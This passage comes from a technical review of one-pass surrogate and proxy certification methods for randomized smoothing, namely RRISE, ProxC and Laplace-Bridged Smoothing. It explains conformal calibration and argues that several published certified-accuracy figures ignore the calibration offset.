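They also point to consistent behaviour across architectures, devices and settings. Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, higher noise trades accuracy for radius, and stricter confidence levels give slightly smaller radii. A formula that consistently overestimated p_A would show the same patterns. Comparing the estimate with a real vote on each image would be a much better test, and a few hundred noisy copies per image would be enough to reveal errors of this size.

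Their experiment with noise training comes closest to such a test. When they trained the ResNet-110 on noisy images, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing certified somewhat fewer images. They suggest that noise training brings the classes closer together and makes the logits more variable, which makes the bridge less accurate and the certificates more conservative. But in their table, noise training raises the sampled certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 0.8% to 41.4%. An estimate that tracked the vote should have risen too, especially since Han and colleagues found linear approximations more accurate on robust networks. More likely, noise training makes the network less confident, which shrinks the large logits that inflate the Dirichlet estimate.

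## Calibrating a surrogate on held-out inputs

Accelerated Smoothing and Laplace-Bridged Smoothing both compute a radius from an estimate of p_A without allowing for error in that estimate. RRISE (Park and colleagues, June 2026) measures the error on held-out images and subtracts a safety margin before computing the radius. The certificate has a statistical guarantee and still takes only one forward pass. But the guarantee is an average over many images, and at strict failure levels the margin grows so large that little or no radius is left. The paper's main results don't show this loss, because the certified accuracies stay the same however large the margin is.

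### From recorded votes to one offset

The method works like this:

1. Run f on 10,000 noisy copies of each training image and store the share of votes for each class.
2. Make a copy of f, called q, and train it to predict the stored shares from the clean image.
3. Take a calibration set of M images that played no part in training. For each one, record q's top class and the probability q_A that q gives it. Then run f on noisy copies of the image and compute b, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the probability that f returns q's class. The residual is q_A − b, the amount by which q may have overestimated.
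4. Sort the M residuals and take one near the top of the list as the offset, δ. If it is negative, set δ to zero.
5. For a new image, run q once. If q_A − δ exceeds one half, return q's class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(q_A − δ). Otherwise abstain.

Only step 5 has to run for each new image. The user receives q's label, but the certificate covers g, as in any method that takes its label from q.

The training loss in step 2 is soft-label cross-entropy. If C_k is the stored vote share for class k and q_k is the predicted one, the loss for an image is

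−(C₁ ln q₁ + … + C_K ln q_K),

which is smallest when the two sets of shares match. Ordinary cross-entropy is the special case in which one class has the whole vote. In their main experiments, Park and colleagues train only the last layer of q and keep f's other weights. Because f learned from noisy images, its internal features should already be fairly stable under noise.

They tested the method on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (pictures like CIFAR-10's, but in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). The noise level was 0.25 for the first two datasets and 0.10 for the others. Unlike Cohen and colleagues, they trained f with at least twice as much noise as they used in the vote. They also clipped noisy pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. The theorem still holds because clipping counts as the first step of f.

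### Why a rank is enough

Steps 3 and 4 are a form of conformal calibration, which uses a model's errors on held-out data to bound its error on the next input. The method assumes exchangeability, but nothing about the model or the shape of the error distribution. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) gives the standard definition, that random variables are exchangeable if reordering them in any way leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable.

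Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 images, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set. The new image also has a residual, though it is never computed. If all 1,001 residuals are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds δ depends only on δ's rank.

Park and colleagues split the failure level into two parts. A part β, always 0.001, covers the Clopper–Pearson bound, and the rest, γ, covers the ranking. They set δ to the residual with rank (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up. For a total of 25%, γ is 0.249, and 1,001 × 0.751 is 751.75, so δ is the 752nd smallest residual. The new residual exceeds it only by taking one of the top 249 places, which has a probability of 249/1,001, or 24.9%. The other levels they tried give these ranks:

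| Failure level | Rank of δ among 1,000 residuals | Calibration residuals above δ | Chance that the new residual exceeds δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 752 | 248 | 24.9% |
| 10% | 902 | 98 | 9.9% |
| 5% | 952 | 48 | 4.9% |
| 1% | 992 | 8 | 0.9% |

At the 1% level, δ is already the ninth largest residual. Splitting the failure level of 0.001 that sampling normally uses evenly between β and γ would take at least 1,999 calibration images. With exactly 1,999, δ would be the largest residual.

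The proof that q_A − δ is a valid lower bound on p_A joins three inequalities for the new image:

q_A − δ ≤ b ≤ P(f returns q's class) ≤ p_A.

The first fails with probability at most γ, by the ranking argument, and the second with probability at most β, because b is a Clopper–Pearson bound. The third always holds, because p_A is the largest of the class probabilities. All three therefore hold with probability at least 1 − β − γ. If they do and q_A − δ is above one half, q's class has more than half of f's votes, so it is also g's class.

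The proof does not require q to be accurate. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, points out that even a bad estimator gets valid coverage on average, and that an accurate one also gets nearly the best possible bounds. A bad surrogate has large residuals, so δ is large and there are few certificates. In this respect RRISE is much safer than Accelerated Smoothing, whose bad predictions lead directly to radii that are too large.

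### What the failure level averages over

Zargarbashi and colleagues note that classical certification is pointwise, meaning that its guarantee applies to each image individually. RRISE's guarantee is marginal, so it holds only on average over many images. Its failure level is a probability over fresh draws of the image, the calibration set and the calibration noise.

No refinement of the calibration can make the guarantee pointwise without further assumptions. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) shows that conditional coverage, which unlike marginal coverage must hold at every input individually, is unattainable except with degenerate prediction sets. For a surrogate, the degenerate case is a lower bound of zero on p_A, which means abstaining on every input. Monte Carlo certification avoids this limit because it samples votes on the image being certified, whereas conformal calibration uses only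 other images.

A low average failure rate can hide a group of inputs on which the method often fails. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that the bounds may systematically fail too often for one subgroup and be too conservative for another. Suppose 90% of images are taken in daylight, where the bound fails 1% of the time, and 10% are taken at night, where it fails 41% of the time. The overall failure rate is the promised 5%, but a user who works at night gets an unsupported bound on about two images in five.

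Abstentions weaken the guarantee in another way. The failure level applies to all images, including those that get no certificate, and an overestimate does no harm on an image that q declines to certify. All the permitted failures could therefore fall on certified images. The failure rate among certificates is at most

α / (share of images certified),

and the proposition gives no tighter limit. On CIFAR-100 at a 10% failure level, RRISE certifies about 43% of images, so up to 23% of its certificates could state too large a radius. Some concentration of this kind is likely, because a high q_A is what earns a certificate, and overestimation raises q_A.

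A developer could get a guarantee for the certified images by calibrating on them alone. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes procedures whose coverage holds within a large region of inputs chosen beforehand. For example, the developer could decide in advance to certify only images with q_A of at least 0.9 and compute δ only from calibration images that meet that condition. The failure level would then apply to this group. If δ came out below 0.4, every image in the group would get a certificate, so the level would apply to the certificates themselves. Park and colleagues do not do this. This approach would require a larger calibration set, since many of the images would be excluded.

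The failure rate also depends on which images happen to be in the calibration set, since a developer calibrates once and then uses the same δ for every image. With 1,000 calibration images and a nominal level of 25%, the long-run rate at which new residuals exceed δ has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points across calibration sets. At the 1% level, the standard deviation is about 0.3 points, or roughly a third of the permitted rate.

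Exchangeability fails when the inputs change after calibration, for instance when a new camera produces images that q handles less well. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that, when the method weights the calibration data, mild departures from exchangeability can cause only mild losses of coverage. Coverage falls below the stated level if errors become more spread out over time and rises above it if they become less spread out. Park and colleagues accept that a deployed system may need monitoring or recalibration. The guarantee does not cover attacked images, for the reasons given earlier.

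### The results at a 25% failure level

The main comparison sets RRISE against sampling with 10,000 noisy copies per image. It gives these certified accuracies at radius 0, in percent:

| Data | RRISE | 10,000 noisy copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FashionMNIST | 87.44 | 87.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.26 | 70.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.91 | 34.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.43 | 27.98 |

Both columns use a failure level of 25%, which is 250 times the usual level for sampling. At that level, the largest gap is 0.84 percentage points, which seems a small loss for replacing 10,000 passes with one.

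Park and colleagues set the sampling method's α to 0.25 to match the surrogate's level, but sampling's guarantee is pointwise, whereas the surrogate's is marginal. The choice also favours the surrogate, because a stricter level would barely reduce the radius that sampling certifies. For an image with a 90% vote over 10,000 copies, tightening α from 25% to 1% lowers the radius only from 1.27σ to 1.24σ. Sampling errors follow a bell curve, so large ones are very rare. A surrogate's errors may not follow one, and a few badly misjudged images in every hundred are enough to make δ large at a strict level.

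The offsets grew quickly as the level became stricter:

| Data | δ at 25% | δ at 10% | δ at 5% | δ at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FashionMNIST | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.66 |

Offsets this large probably come from images on which q and g disagree about the label. If q gives a class a probability of 0.8 and only 10% of f's votes go to that class, the residual is 0.7. On CIFAR-100, the 5% level means that about 49 in every 1,000 calibration images had a residual of 0.57 or more. The same offset applies to every image, so these errors weaken the certificates for the other images too. A small vote by f, like the one in Accelerated Smoothing, could catch many of the disagreements and turn them into abstentions. Including this check in the calibration would probably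 give a smaller δ, but it would require about a hundred passes per image.

### Certified accuracies that ignore the offset

Park and colleagues count an image towards certified accuracy at radius 0 only if its label is correct and q_A − δ exceeds one half, so a larger offset δ should lower this accuracy. In their tables, however, the accuracy is the same at all four failure levels: 70.26% on CIFAR-10, 33.91% on CIFAR-100 and 27.43% on Tiny ImageNet.

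Some of these values of δ are too large for RRISE to certify any image. On CIFAR-100 at the 1% level, δ = 0.76, so even an image with q_A = 1 is left with only 0.24 after subtracting δ, and certified accuracy is zero. It is also zero on CIFAR-100 at 5% and on Tiny ImageNet at 1%.

Other columns in the same tables do respond to δ, and they make it possible to recover the correct figure in several cases. Park and colleagues also report the share of images for which q_A − δ lies between 0.5 and 0.75, along with the accuracy on those images. When δ is 0.25 or more, no image can exceed 0.75, so this band contains every certified image. Multiplying the share by the accuracy then gives the certified accuracy at radius 0:

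| Data | Failure level | Images certified | Accuracy on those images | Certified accuracy | Figure in the paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FashionMNIST | 1% | 94.1% | 90.1% | 84.8% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 54.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 42.8% | 55.2% | 23.6% | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% and 1% | 0% | – | 0% | 33.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10% | 61.5% | 36.5% | 22.5% | 27.4% |
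| Tiny ImageNet | 5% | 43.2% | 44.1% | 19.1% | 27.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1% | 0% | – | 0% | 27.4% |

The products are approximate because the inputs are averages over three runs, but rounding can't account for differences of this size.

The most likely explanation is that the evaluation counted correct labels without checking whether q_A − δ was above one half. The sampling results suggest the same error. More noisy copies should raise certified accuracy at radius 0, because narrower majorities then pass the test. At α = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, going from 500 copies to 10,000 should add roughly 0.3 points, but the paper reports a drop from 70.98% to 70.88%. If both columns of the main comparison are close to ordinary accuracy, the comparison mostly shows that q labels clean images about as well as g does, which is useful in a surrogate but provides little information about the certificates.

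The tables don't contain enough information to correct the results at the 25% level exactly. But a smaller δ can only increase the number of certified images, so the figures recovered at stricter levels are lower limits. The true certified accuracy is between 23.6% and 33.9% on CIFAR-100 and between 22.5% and 27.4% on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, where δ is only 0.02, it is probably within a few points of the 70.26% in the paper.

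The certified ratio shows a clearer loss. Park and colleagues also report how radii are distributed among certified images. On CIFAR-100 at the 25% level, about a third of RRISE's certified images have radii between 0.5 and 0.75, and these make up 24.2% of the test set, so RRISE must certify about 73% of the set overall. The same calculation gives about 93% for sampling. At a radius of 0.0875, the largest in their tables for this dataset, the shares are about 37% for RRISE and 68% for sampling. On CIFAR-10 the certified ratios are much closer, at about 94% for RRISE and 97% for sampling.

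With 73% of images certified, a 25% failure level allows up to 34% of the CIFAR-100 certificates to be wrong.

### The radius that is left

The offset also puts a ceiling on the radius. Since q_A can't exceed 1, no image can get more than σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ). Sampling has a ceiling too, which depends on the number of copies. For CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.25, the two compare as follows:

| Failure level | Largest radius with RRISE | Largest radius with 10,000 copies | Unanimous copies needed to match RRISE's largest radius |
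| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.51 | 0.91 | about 70 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.88 | 16 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.86 | 13 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.83 | 10 |

At the 1% level, ten noisy copies of an input that all received the same label would certify a radius as large as any RRISE can give, with a pointwise guarantee. They would need no pilot batch, because q's label could serve as the guess. A perturbation of length 0.06 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each pixel value by less than a third of one brightness step.

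The last column shows the most favourable case for sampling, in which all ten copies agree. Ten copies of an image with a 90% vote will usually not be unanimous, and a single dissenting vote would reduce the bound. But if q correctly predicts that image's p_A of 0.9, subtracting 0.40 leaves exactly one half, so RRISE gives it no certificate, whereas 10,000 copies would certify a radius of 0.31.

Park and colleagues' tables report radii only up to 0.175 for CIFAR-10, or 0.7σ, although sampling at their settings can certify up to 3.6σ. The offset reduces the radius most when the radius is large. At σ = 0.25, an image with a p_A of 0.99 has a true radius of 0.58, and subtracting the offset of 0.02 from a perfect prediction of p_A lowers the radius to 0.47. Both values are far above the largest radius in the tables, so the results cover only the range in which calibration reduces the radius least.

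### Whether the loss or the starting weights matter more

Park and colleagues also tested the surrogate from Accelerated Smoothing, with its Jensen–Shannon loss and random starting weights, and calibrated it the same way as their own. It was slightly more accurate than RRISE on CIFAR-10 but much less accurate on the harder datasets, with 17.76% on CIFAR-100 and 22.37% on Tiny ImageNet. From these figures they calculate that RRISE's certified accuracy is 1.91 and 1.23 times as high. But the older surrogate's offsets on these two datasets are 0.98 and 0.65, so it certifies nothing on either after calibration, and these ratios too compare plain accuracies.

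They attribute the difference partly to the loss. The stored vote shares are estimated from n copies, so they contain sampling noise. Cross-entropy is linear in those shares, so the noise averages out of its gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is not linear in them, so the noise shifts its average gradient by an amount proportional to 1/n.

The mathematics is correct, but the effect is far too small to explain the collapse. With two classes, a true share p and n copies per training image, the noise moves the prediction that minimizes the average Jensen–Shannon loss by (2p − 1)/(4n), to second order. For n = 10,000, that is at most 0.000025. Increasing n from 500 to 10,000 makes this bias twenty times smaller, yet the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell slightly, from 17.97% to 17.76%.

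Another set of experiments varies the starting weights. The table gives accuracy in percent, then the offset at the 25% level. In these experiments, training updated all the weights of the cross-entropy networks, not just the last layer.

| Data | Cross-entropy, from f | Cross-entropy, random start | Jensen–Shannon, from f | Jensen–Shannon, random start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.93 / 0.01 | 72.56 / 0.19 | 72.77 / 0.03 | 72.79 / 0.28 |
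| CIFAR-100 | 35.80 / 0.00 | 24.21 / 0.73 | 40.04 / 0.42 | 17.76 / 0.98 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.87 / 0.01 | 24.71 / 0.57 | 29.06 / 0.23 | 22.37 / 0.65 |

Most of the collapse comes from starting at random weights. Starting from f instead raises the Jensen–Shannon surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 17.76% to 40.04%, the highest of the four. The gradient bias is of the same kind in both runs, so it can't explain the first run's low accuracy. Cross-entropy also does badly from random weights, and its offset of 0.73 on CIFAR-100 rules out any certificate.

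A likely reason is that the surrogate is trained on only one version of each image. The stored votes apply only to that exact version, so the developer can't randomly crop or flip it the way Park and colleagues did when training f. A network trained from scratch on 50,000 fixed images in 100 classes can easily memorize them. A copy of f already has features that work on new images and needs little adjustment. On CIFAR-100, the cross-entropy network that started from f performed best after only two passes through the training images.

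The choice of loss may still affect the certificates. When both surrogates start from the same weights on CIFAR-100, the Jensen–Shannon one labels more images correctly than the cross-entropy one but overestimates the vote more, so it needs an offset of 0.42 while the cross-entropy one needs none. With that offset, it certifies 29.8% of images and labels 74.3% of those correctly, for a certified accuracy of about 22% instead of the 40.04% in the paper.

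Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss function, because Park and colleagues used different rules to choose the final version of each network. For the network trained with cross-entropy, they kept the version with the smallest error in the top-class probability on held-out images. For the one trained with Jensen–Shannon, they kept the version with the best certified performance according to the surrogate's own estimates, a rule that doesn't penalize overestimation. Choosing both networks by the same rule would show how much of the difference in δ remains.

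The same table suggests that RRISE could do better than its main results. Training all the weights from f, instead of only the last layer, reduces the 25% offset from 0.16 to zero on CIFAR-100 and from 0.10 to 0.01 on Tiny ImageNet, and slightly raises accuracy on both. Park and colleagues used the last-layer version when testing stricter levels, where a smaller offset would matter most.

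## Proxy certificates that allow for attacked inputs

ProxC, a method by Zargarbashi and colleagues, has a guarantee that covers images an attacker has altered, which RRISE's guarantee does not. Unlike RRISE, it doesn't require training a new network. It measures the existing network's confidence on one noisy copy of the input and approves the label if the confidence exceeds a threshold. The threshold limits false approvals, which are inputs approved even though an attack has changed their label. In most of the experiments, the limit is 5% of all inputs.

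ProxC's guarantee is marginal, like RRISE's. Each approval is for one radius r, chosen in advance, and ProxC does not give each image its own radius.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold comes from a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*. It extends the ranking argument behind RRISE to any loss between 0 and 1 that can only fall as a threshold λ rises. With n calibration inputs, the developer picks the lowest λ for which

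(1 + L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration input i. The expected loss on a new input is then at most α. The 1 in the numerator stands for the new input, whose loss is unknown and could be as large as 1.

If the developer knew all n + 1 losses, they could pick the lowest threshold at which the average loss is at most α. Exchangeability makes the new input equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold would equal the average. The developer's formula uses the largest possible loss for the new input, so it gives a threshold at least as high. A higher threshold cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α. In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' tests, the loss was the share of a gut polyp's pixels that a medical-imaging model missed. With a limit of 10% and 1,000 calibration images, the average loss was 9.87%.

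For ProxC, the loss should be 1 when an attack has changed the label and the proxy approves it anyway. Nobody can measure this directly on calibration images, because finding the worst attack on an image is as hard as certifying it. Zargarbashi and colleagues instead use a loss that is easy to compute and never smaller than this one. It is 1 if the proxy approves the received image and the clean image behind it has no standard certificate. When the clean image has a certificate, no attack within r can change its label, so the approval cannot be false. The method assumes that the attack succeeds on any image without one.

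The procedure has four steps:

1. For each clean calibration image, take the majority label from 50 noisy copies. Run f on 1,950 more to decide whether the image has a standard certificate at radius r.
2. Draw one more noisy copy of each image and record f's confidence in that label.
3. Count the uncertified images whose confidence exceeds λ. Choose the lowest λ for which (1 + count)/(n + 1) is within the tolerance for radius r.
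4. For a new image, take the majority label from 50 noisy copies and draw one more copy. Approve the label if f's confidence in it exceeds λ, and otherwise abstain.

The calibration images need no labels, but they must not come from f's training data. The user never sees the clean version of an attacked image and does not need to, because the clean version's certificate matters only for the average that calibration has already bounded.

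### Tightening the tolerance

Calibration by itself limits false approvals only on clean images. The noise extends the limit to attacked ones. For a fixed λ, approval is a yes-or-no function of the noisy picture, just like a vote for one class, so the same theorem limits how fast it can change. If the proxy approves a share β of the noisy copies of a clean image, an attack of size r can raise that share to at most

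Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) + r/σ).

This bound is for one image, while calibration controls an average over images. The curve is concave in β, meaning that it flattens as β grows, so the average of the raised shares is at most what the formula gives for the average share. It is therefore enough to hold the rate on clean images to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

because an attack can then raise it to α at most. For α = 0.05 and σ = 0.5:

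| Radius r | Tolerance on clean images | Smallest usable calibration set | Uncertified images the proxy may approve out of 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0% | 19 | 24 |
| 0.12 | 3.0% | 33 | 13 |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 62 | 7 |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 244 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | about 1,200 | none possible |

At r = 0.75, the tolerance is smaller than 1/501, so with 500 or fewer calibration images, the 1 that stands for the new input is enough to exceed it and the proxy has to reject everything. Zargarbashi and colleagues used between 200 and 500 calibration images in most experiments, which would explain why their tables have no ProxC results at this radius. The rule also matches their other CIFAR-10 results. With 500 images, it correctly predicts that a 2% limit fails at r = 0.5, which requires nearly 900 images, and that a 10% limit works at r = 0.75, which requires about 370.

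Only the clean images have to be exchangeable, because the attacked image never enters the calibration average. Calibration accounts for the random draw of the next clean image, and the smoothing bound holds for any change an attacker makes to that image within distance r.

This single-copy argument comes from *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025), which concerns prediction sets, lists of labels that include the correct one with a chosen probability. Earlier smoothing-based methods ran the network on many noisy copies of each input to bound its scores. The paper's method, RCP1, uses one copy and calibrates for higher coverage than it must keep under attack. To keep 90% coverage under attacks of size 0.25 at σ = 0.5, it calibrates for 96.3%. With a diffusion denoiser and a vision transformer, RCP1 processed 5,000 ImageNet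 images in under three minutes, while a comparable method with 128 copies per image took almost six hours.

With ProxC, as with RCP1, the output for one image varies more from one noise draw to the next, and the guarantee under attack fails if the noise is fixed, because an attacker could then find a perturbation that works with that particular noise. The system therefore has to draw fresh noise for every query, which gives an attacker who can resubmit an image another chance each time. If an altered image has a 5% chance of approval, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed 64% of the time.

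### A label that changes under attack

The proof assumes that approval is a fixed function of the noisy picture. But in the published procedure, approval depends on f's confidence in the label that won the vote, and a successful attack changes that label.

Suppose f labels 55% of a clean image's noisy copies "cat" with a confidence of 0.7, and the other 45% "dog" with a confidence of 0.99. If λ is 0.9, f's confidence in "cat" is always below λ, so this image never counts as a false approval during calibration. A small perturbation can make "dog" the majority label, and the proxy then approves the wrong label about half the time.

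The developer can close this gap by counting an uncertified calibration image whenever f's confidence in any class exceeds λ. Zargarbashi and colleagues mention this rule as an example of a proxy, and the proof is valid for it, but their algorithm and experiments use the confidence in the winning label. Switching to the any-class rule could only raise the threshold or leave it unchanged, so ProxC might approve fewer images than in the results below.

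### Results on ImageNet

The table compares ProxC with standard sampling at σ = 0.5 and a 5% limit. All figures except r are percentages, and each pair gives the certified ratio followed by the certified accuracy. Sampling used 2,000 noisy copies for the ResNet-50 and 10,000 for the vision transformer (ViT), which has a diffusion denoiser in front of it.

| Network | r | Sampling | ProxC | False-approval rate | Tolerance on clean images |
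| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 78.79 / 60.00 | 72.88 / 56.78 | 4.17 | 5.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 70.06 / 56.08 | 56.11 / 48.53 | 2.29 | 2.71 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 64.91 / 53.61 | 46.29 / 41.70 | 1.25 | 1.60 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 54.65 / 47.62 | 29.01 / 28.04 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| ViT | 0 | 91.81 / 59.42 | 95.00 / 59.62 | 5.79 | 5.00 |
| ViT | 0.25 | 78.96 / 55.23 | 58.56 / 46.96 | 1.83 | 1.60 |
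| ViT | 0.50 | 68.44 / 51.60 | 37.54 / 34.04 | 0.31 | 0.41 |

ProxC keeps 87% of the ResNet's certified accuracy at r = 0.14 but only 59% at r = 0.5. It also approves many more images when the limit on false approvals is higher. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.25, where sampling certifies 61.2% of images, ProxC approves 20.8% with a 2% limit, 29.6% with a 5% limit and 38.5% with a 10% limit.

The false-approval rate here is the share of clean test images that ProxC approves and sampling does not certify. Because the images are clean, the tightened tolerance is a better comparison than 5%, and most of the rates are fairly close to it. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the rate is almost always well below 5%, but the low rates at larger radii result from the tightening and do not indicate an extra safety margin. The ViT's rate exceeds its tolerance at two radii, which can happen because the guarantee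 also averages over calibration sets.

As with RRISE, the rate of false approvals can be much higher among approved inputs than among all inputs. If an attack at r = 0.5 left the approval rate at 29%, up to 17% of the approvals could be false. The rate can also be high among inputs whose label an attack changes. At r = 0.14, about 30% of ImageNet images have no certificate. If an attack changed the label of all of them, the proxy could approve up to one in six without exceeding the limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues considered limiting the rate among inputs with changed labels directly, but decided against it because its estimate becomes unstable when attacks can change few labels.

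### Counting the passes

The paper's abstract says that ProxC reduces the cost of certification to a single forward pass. That excludes the passes needed for the label. The full count per input for the ResNet-50 is:

| Method | Label | Certificate | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard sampling | 50 | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC, standalone | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| ProxC with fallback, r = 0.14 | 50 | 779 | 829 |
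| ProxC with fallback, r = 0.50 | 50 | 1,462 | 1,512 |
| ProxC-A, a variant | 1, shared with the certificate | – | 1 |

In fallback mode, the system runs the standard certificate on every input that the proxy rejects. The average number of passes therefore grows with the rejection rate, and the speed-up falls from 2.4-fold at r = 0.14 to 1.3-fold at r = 0.5. The figure of 829 passes is based on a rejection rate of 39.9%, but the approval rate in the main results implies a rejection rate of 43.9% and about 907 passes.

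With fallback, the certified ratio at r = 0.14 is 72.35%, compared with 70.06% from sampling. The extra 2.29 points are exactly the false approvals. Fallback recovers the certificates that the proxy missed but does not recheck the inputs that the proxy approved, so the guarantee is still only marginal.

The savings look smaller when ProxC is compared with standard sampling that uses only 100 passes. At r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, a certificate requires a lower bound on p_A of about 61%. With 50 copies for the certificate and a failure level of 0.001, 42 matching votes are enough. Interpolating between the sampling results in the table above suggests that about 57% of images would pass and that certified accuracy would be about 49%. Standard sampling with 100 passes would thus roughly match ProxC's results with 51 passes, and would give a pointwise guarantee. At r = 0.25, the same method gives an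 estimated certified ratio of about 52%, compared with ProxC's 46%.

Fallback compares even less well with standard sampling. If standard sampling used 829 passes per image, an image would need about 66% of the votes to be certified at r = 0.14, instead of 64% with 2,000 passes. That would lower the certified ratio by little more than a percentage point. Zargarbashi and colleagues conclude from their tests that sampling cannot be reduced to an acceptable number of passes. This is true for a few passes, but 100 passes seem to work well at small radii.

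### A one-pass variant and a heavier calibration

ProxC-A avoids the 50 passes for the label by running f on one noisy copy and using the result for both the label and the confidence. Calibration compares f's label for each clean image with its label for one noisy copy, so it needs no standard certificates. The loss is 1 if the labels differ and the confidence exceeds λ. The guarantee limits how often the system approves a label that differs from f's label for the clean image.

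This guarantee covers the answer the user receives, which RRISE's does not. It also avoids the problem with changed labels, because the noisy image alone determines both the label and the approval. But the label is random, so it can differ between runs on the same image, and an approval does not certify any fixed classifier.

On attacked CIFAR-10 images at r = 0.25, ProxC-A approved 28.8% and had a certified accuracy of 25.2%, compared with 27.8% and 23.8% for ProxC, which used 51 times as many passes. ProxC-A did worse at smaller radii. At r = 0.06, it approved 43.2% of images, compared with 55.5% for ProxC.

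ProxC-H uses more computation for calibration than ProxC, which tightens the tolerance as if every image had the same chance of approval, the worst case. Suppose instead that the proxy always approves one uncertified image in a hundred and never approves the others. An attack cannot raise a chance of 100% or, under Gaussian noise, a chance of zero, so the true rate stays at 1%. Applying the formula to the average of 1% at r = 0.5 and σ = 0.5 would give 9%. ProxC-H avoids this overestimate by estimating each calibration image's chance of approval from up to 20,000 noisy copies, applying the formula to each estimate and then averaging the results. It chooses the threshold with one batch of noise and checks it with a fresh batch, for the same reason that CERTIFY uses two batches.

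The benefit appears at larger radii. With the ViT at r = 0.5, ProxC-H approved 49.8% of images and had a certified accuracy of 42.1%, compared with 37.5% and 34.0% for ProxC. At r = 0.75, where ProxC approved nothing, ProxC-H approved 38.9%. At r = 0.12, ProxC-H did no better than ProxC. ProxC-H still needs 51 passes per input after calibration.

### Text instead of images

Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested ProxC on RoBERTa, a language model, which sorted news articles into four topics. The noise deletes each token (a word or part of a word) with probability p_del. The standard certificate comes from *CERT-ED* (2024), which extended deletion smoothing to text classification with more than two classes. This certificate covers up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions of tokens.

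| Tokens changed | Certified by sampling | Approved by ProxC | Approved without a standard certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 98.5% | 100.0% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% | 3.3% |

Every false-approval rate is below 5%, but at five tokens the proxy approves so few texts that nearly three-quarters of its approvals lack a standard certificate. Essentially all of the texts without one were labeled correctly, so the missing certificates are a problem of robustness rather than accuracy.

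The paper presents these as guarantees against inserted tokens, with a tolerance of α multiplied by p_del once for each token, but that bound applies to deleted tokens. If the proxy never approves a noisy copy of the clean text, and an attacker inserts one token that causes approval whenever it survives the noise, the chance of approval rises from zero to 1 − p_del. Under the paper's bound, it would stay at zero.

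The bound is correct for deletions. With probability p_del to the power r, the noise removes from the clean text the same r tokens that the attacker deleted. In that case, the remaining text has the same distribution as a noisy copy of the attacked text, so the attack can multiply the chance of approval by at most 1/p_del for each deleted token. The text results can therefore support a guarantee against deletions, subject to the problem with changed labels, but not against insertions.

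### False approvals under attack and by class

To test the guarantee, Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with a method designed to fool smoothed classifiers. At radii from 0.06 to 0.5, the average false-approval rate was at most 0.69% for ProxC and at most 3.53% for ProxC-A.

This test is limited. A false approval requires both a changed label and high confidence on a fresh noisy copy, so an attack that aimed for both would be a harder test. The counting method also seems to differ from the one in the clean-image experiments. At r = 0, where the attack cannot change anything, ProxC's rate was 1.91%, compared with about 5% on clean images. The low rates therefore do not show how much the attack increased false approvals.

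The appendix also breaks down the clean-image rates by class. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.25, the rate exceeded the 1.60% tolerance for trucks (2.63%) and cars (2.59%). By the smoothing bound, an attack could raise the rate for trucks to as much as 7.5%. Because the proxy approves few cats and deer, a larger share of its approvals in these two classes lacked a standard certificate, about 12% at r = 0.12 compared with 4% for ships.

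False approvals were most common just above the threshold. At r = 0.12, images with confidence between 0.66 and 0.88 had a false-approval rate of 10 to 11%, compared with 0.1% for the most confident tenth. A system could send borderline approvals to the standard certificate, which would catch many of the false approvals the current fallback misses.

Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each class, which would require more calibration images. At r = 0.25, each class would need at least 62 images, or 62,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The guarantee would also need a new argument, because an attack that changes the predicted class would change which threshold applies.

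### Where an average guarantee is enough

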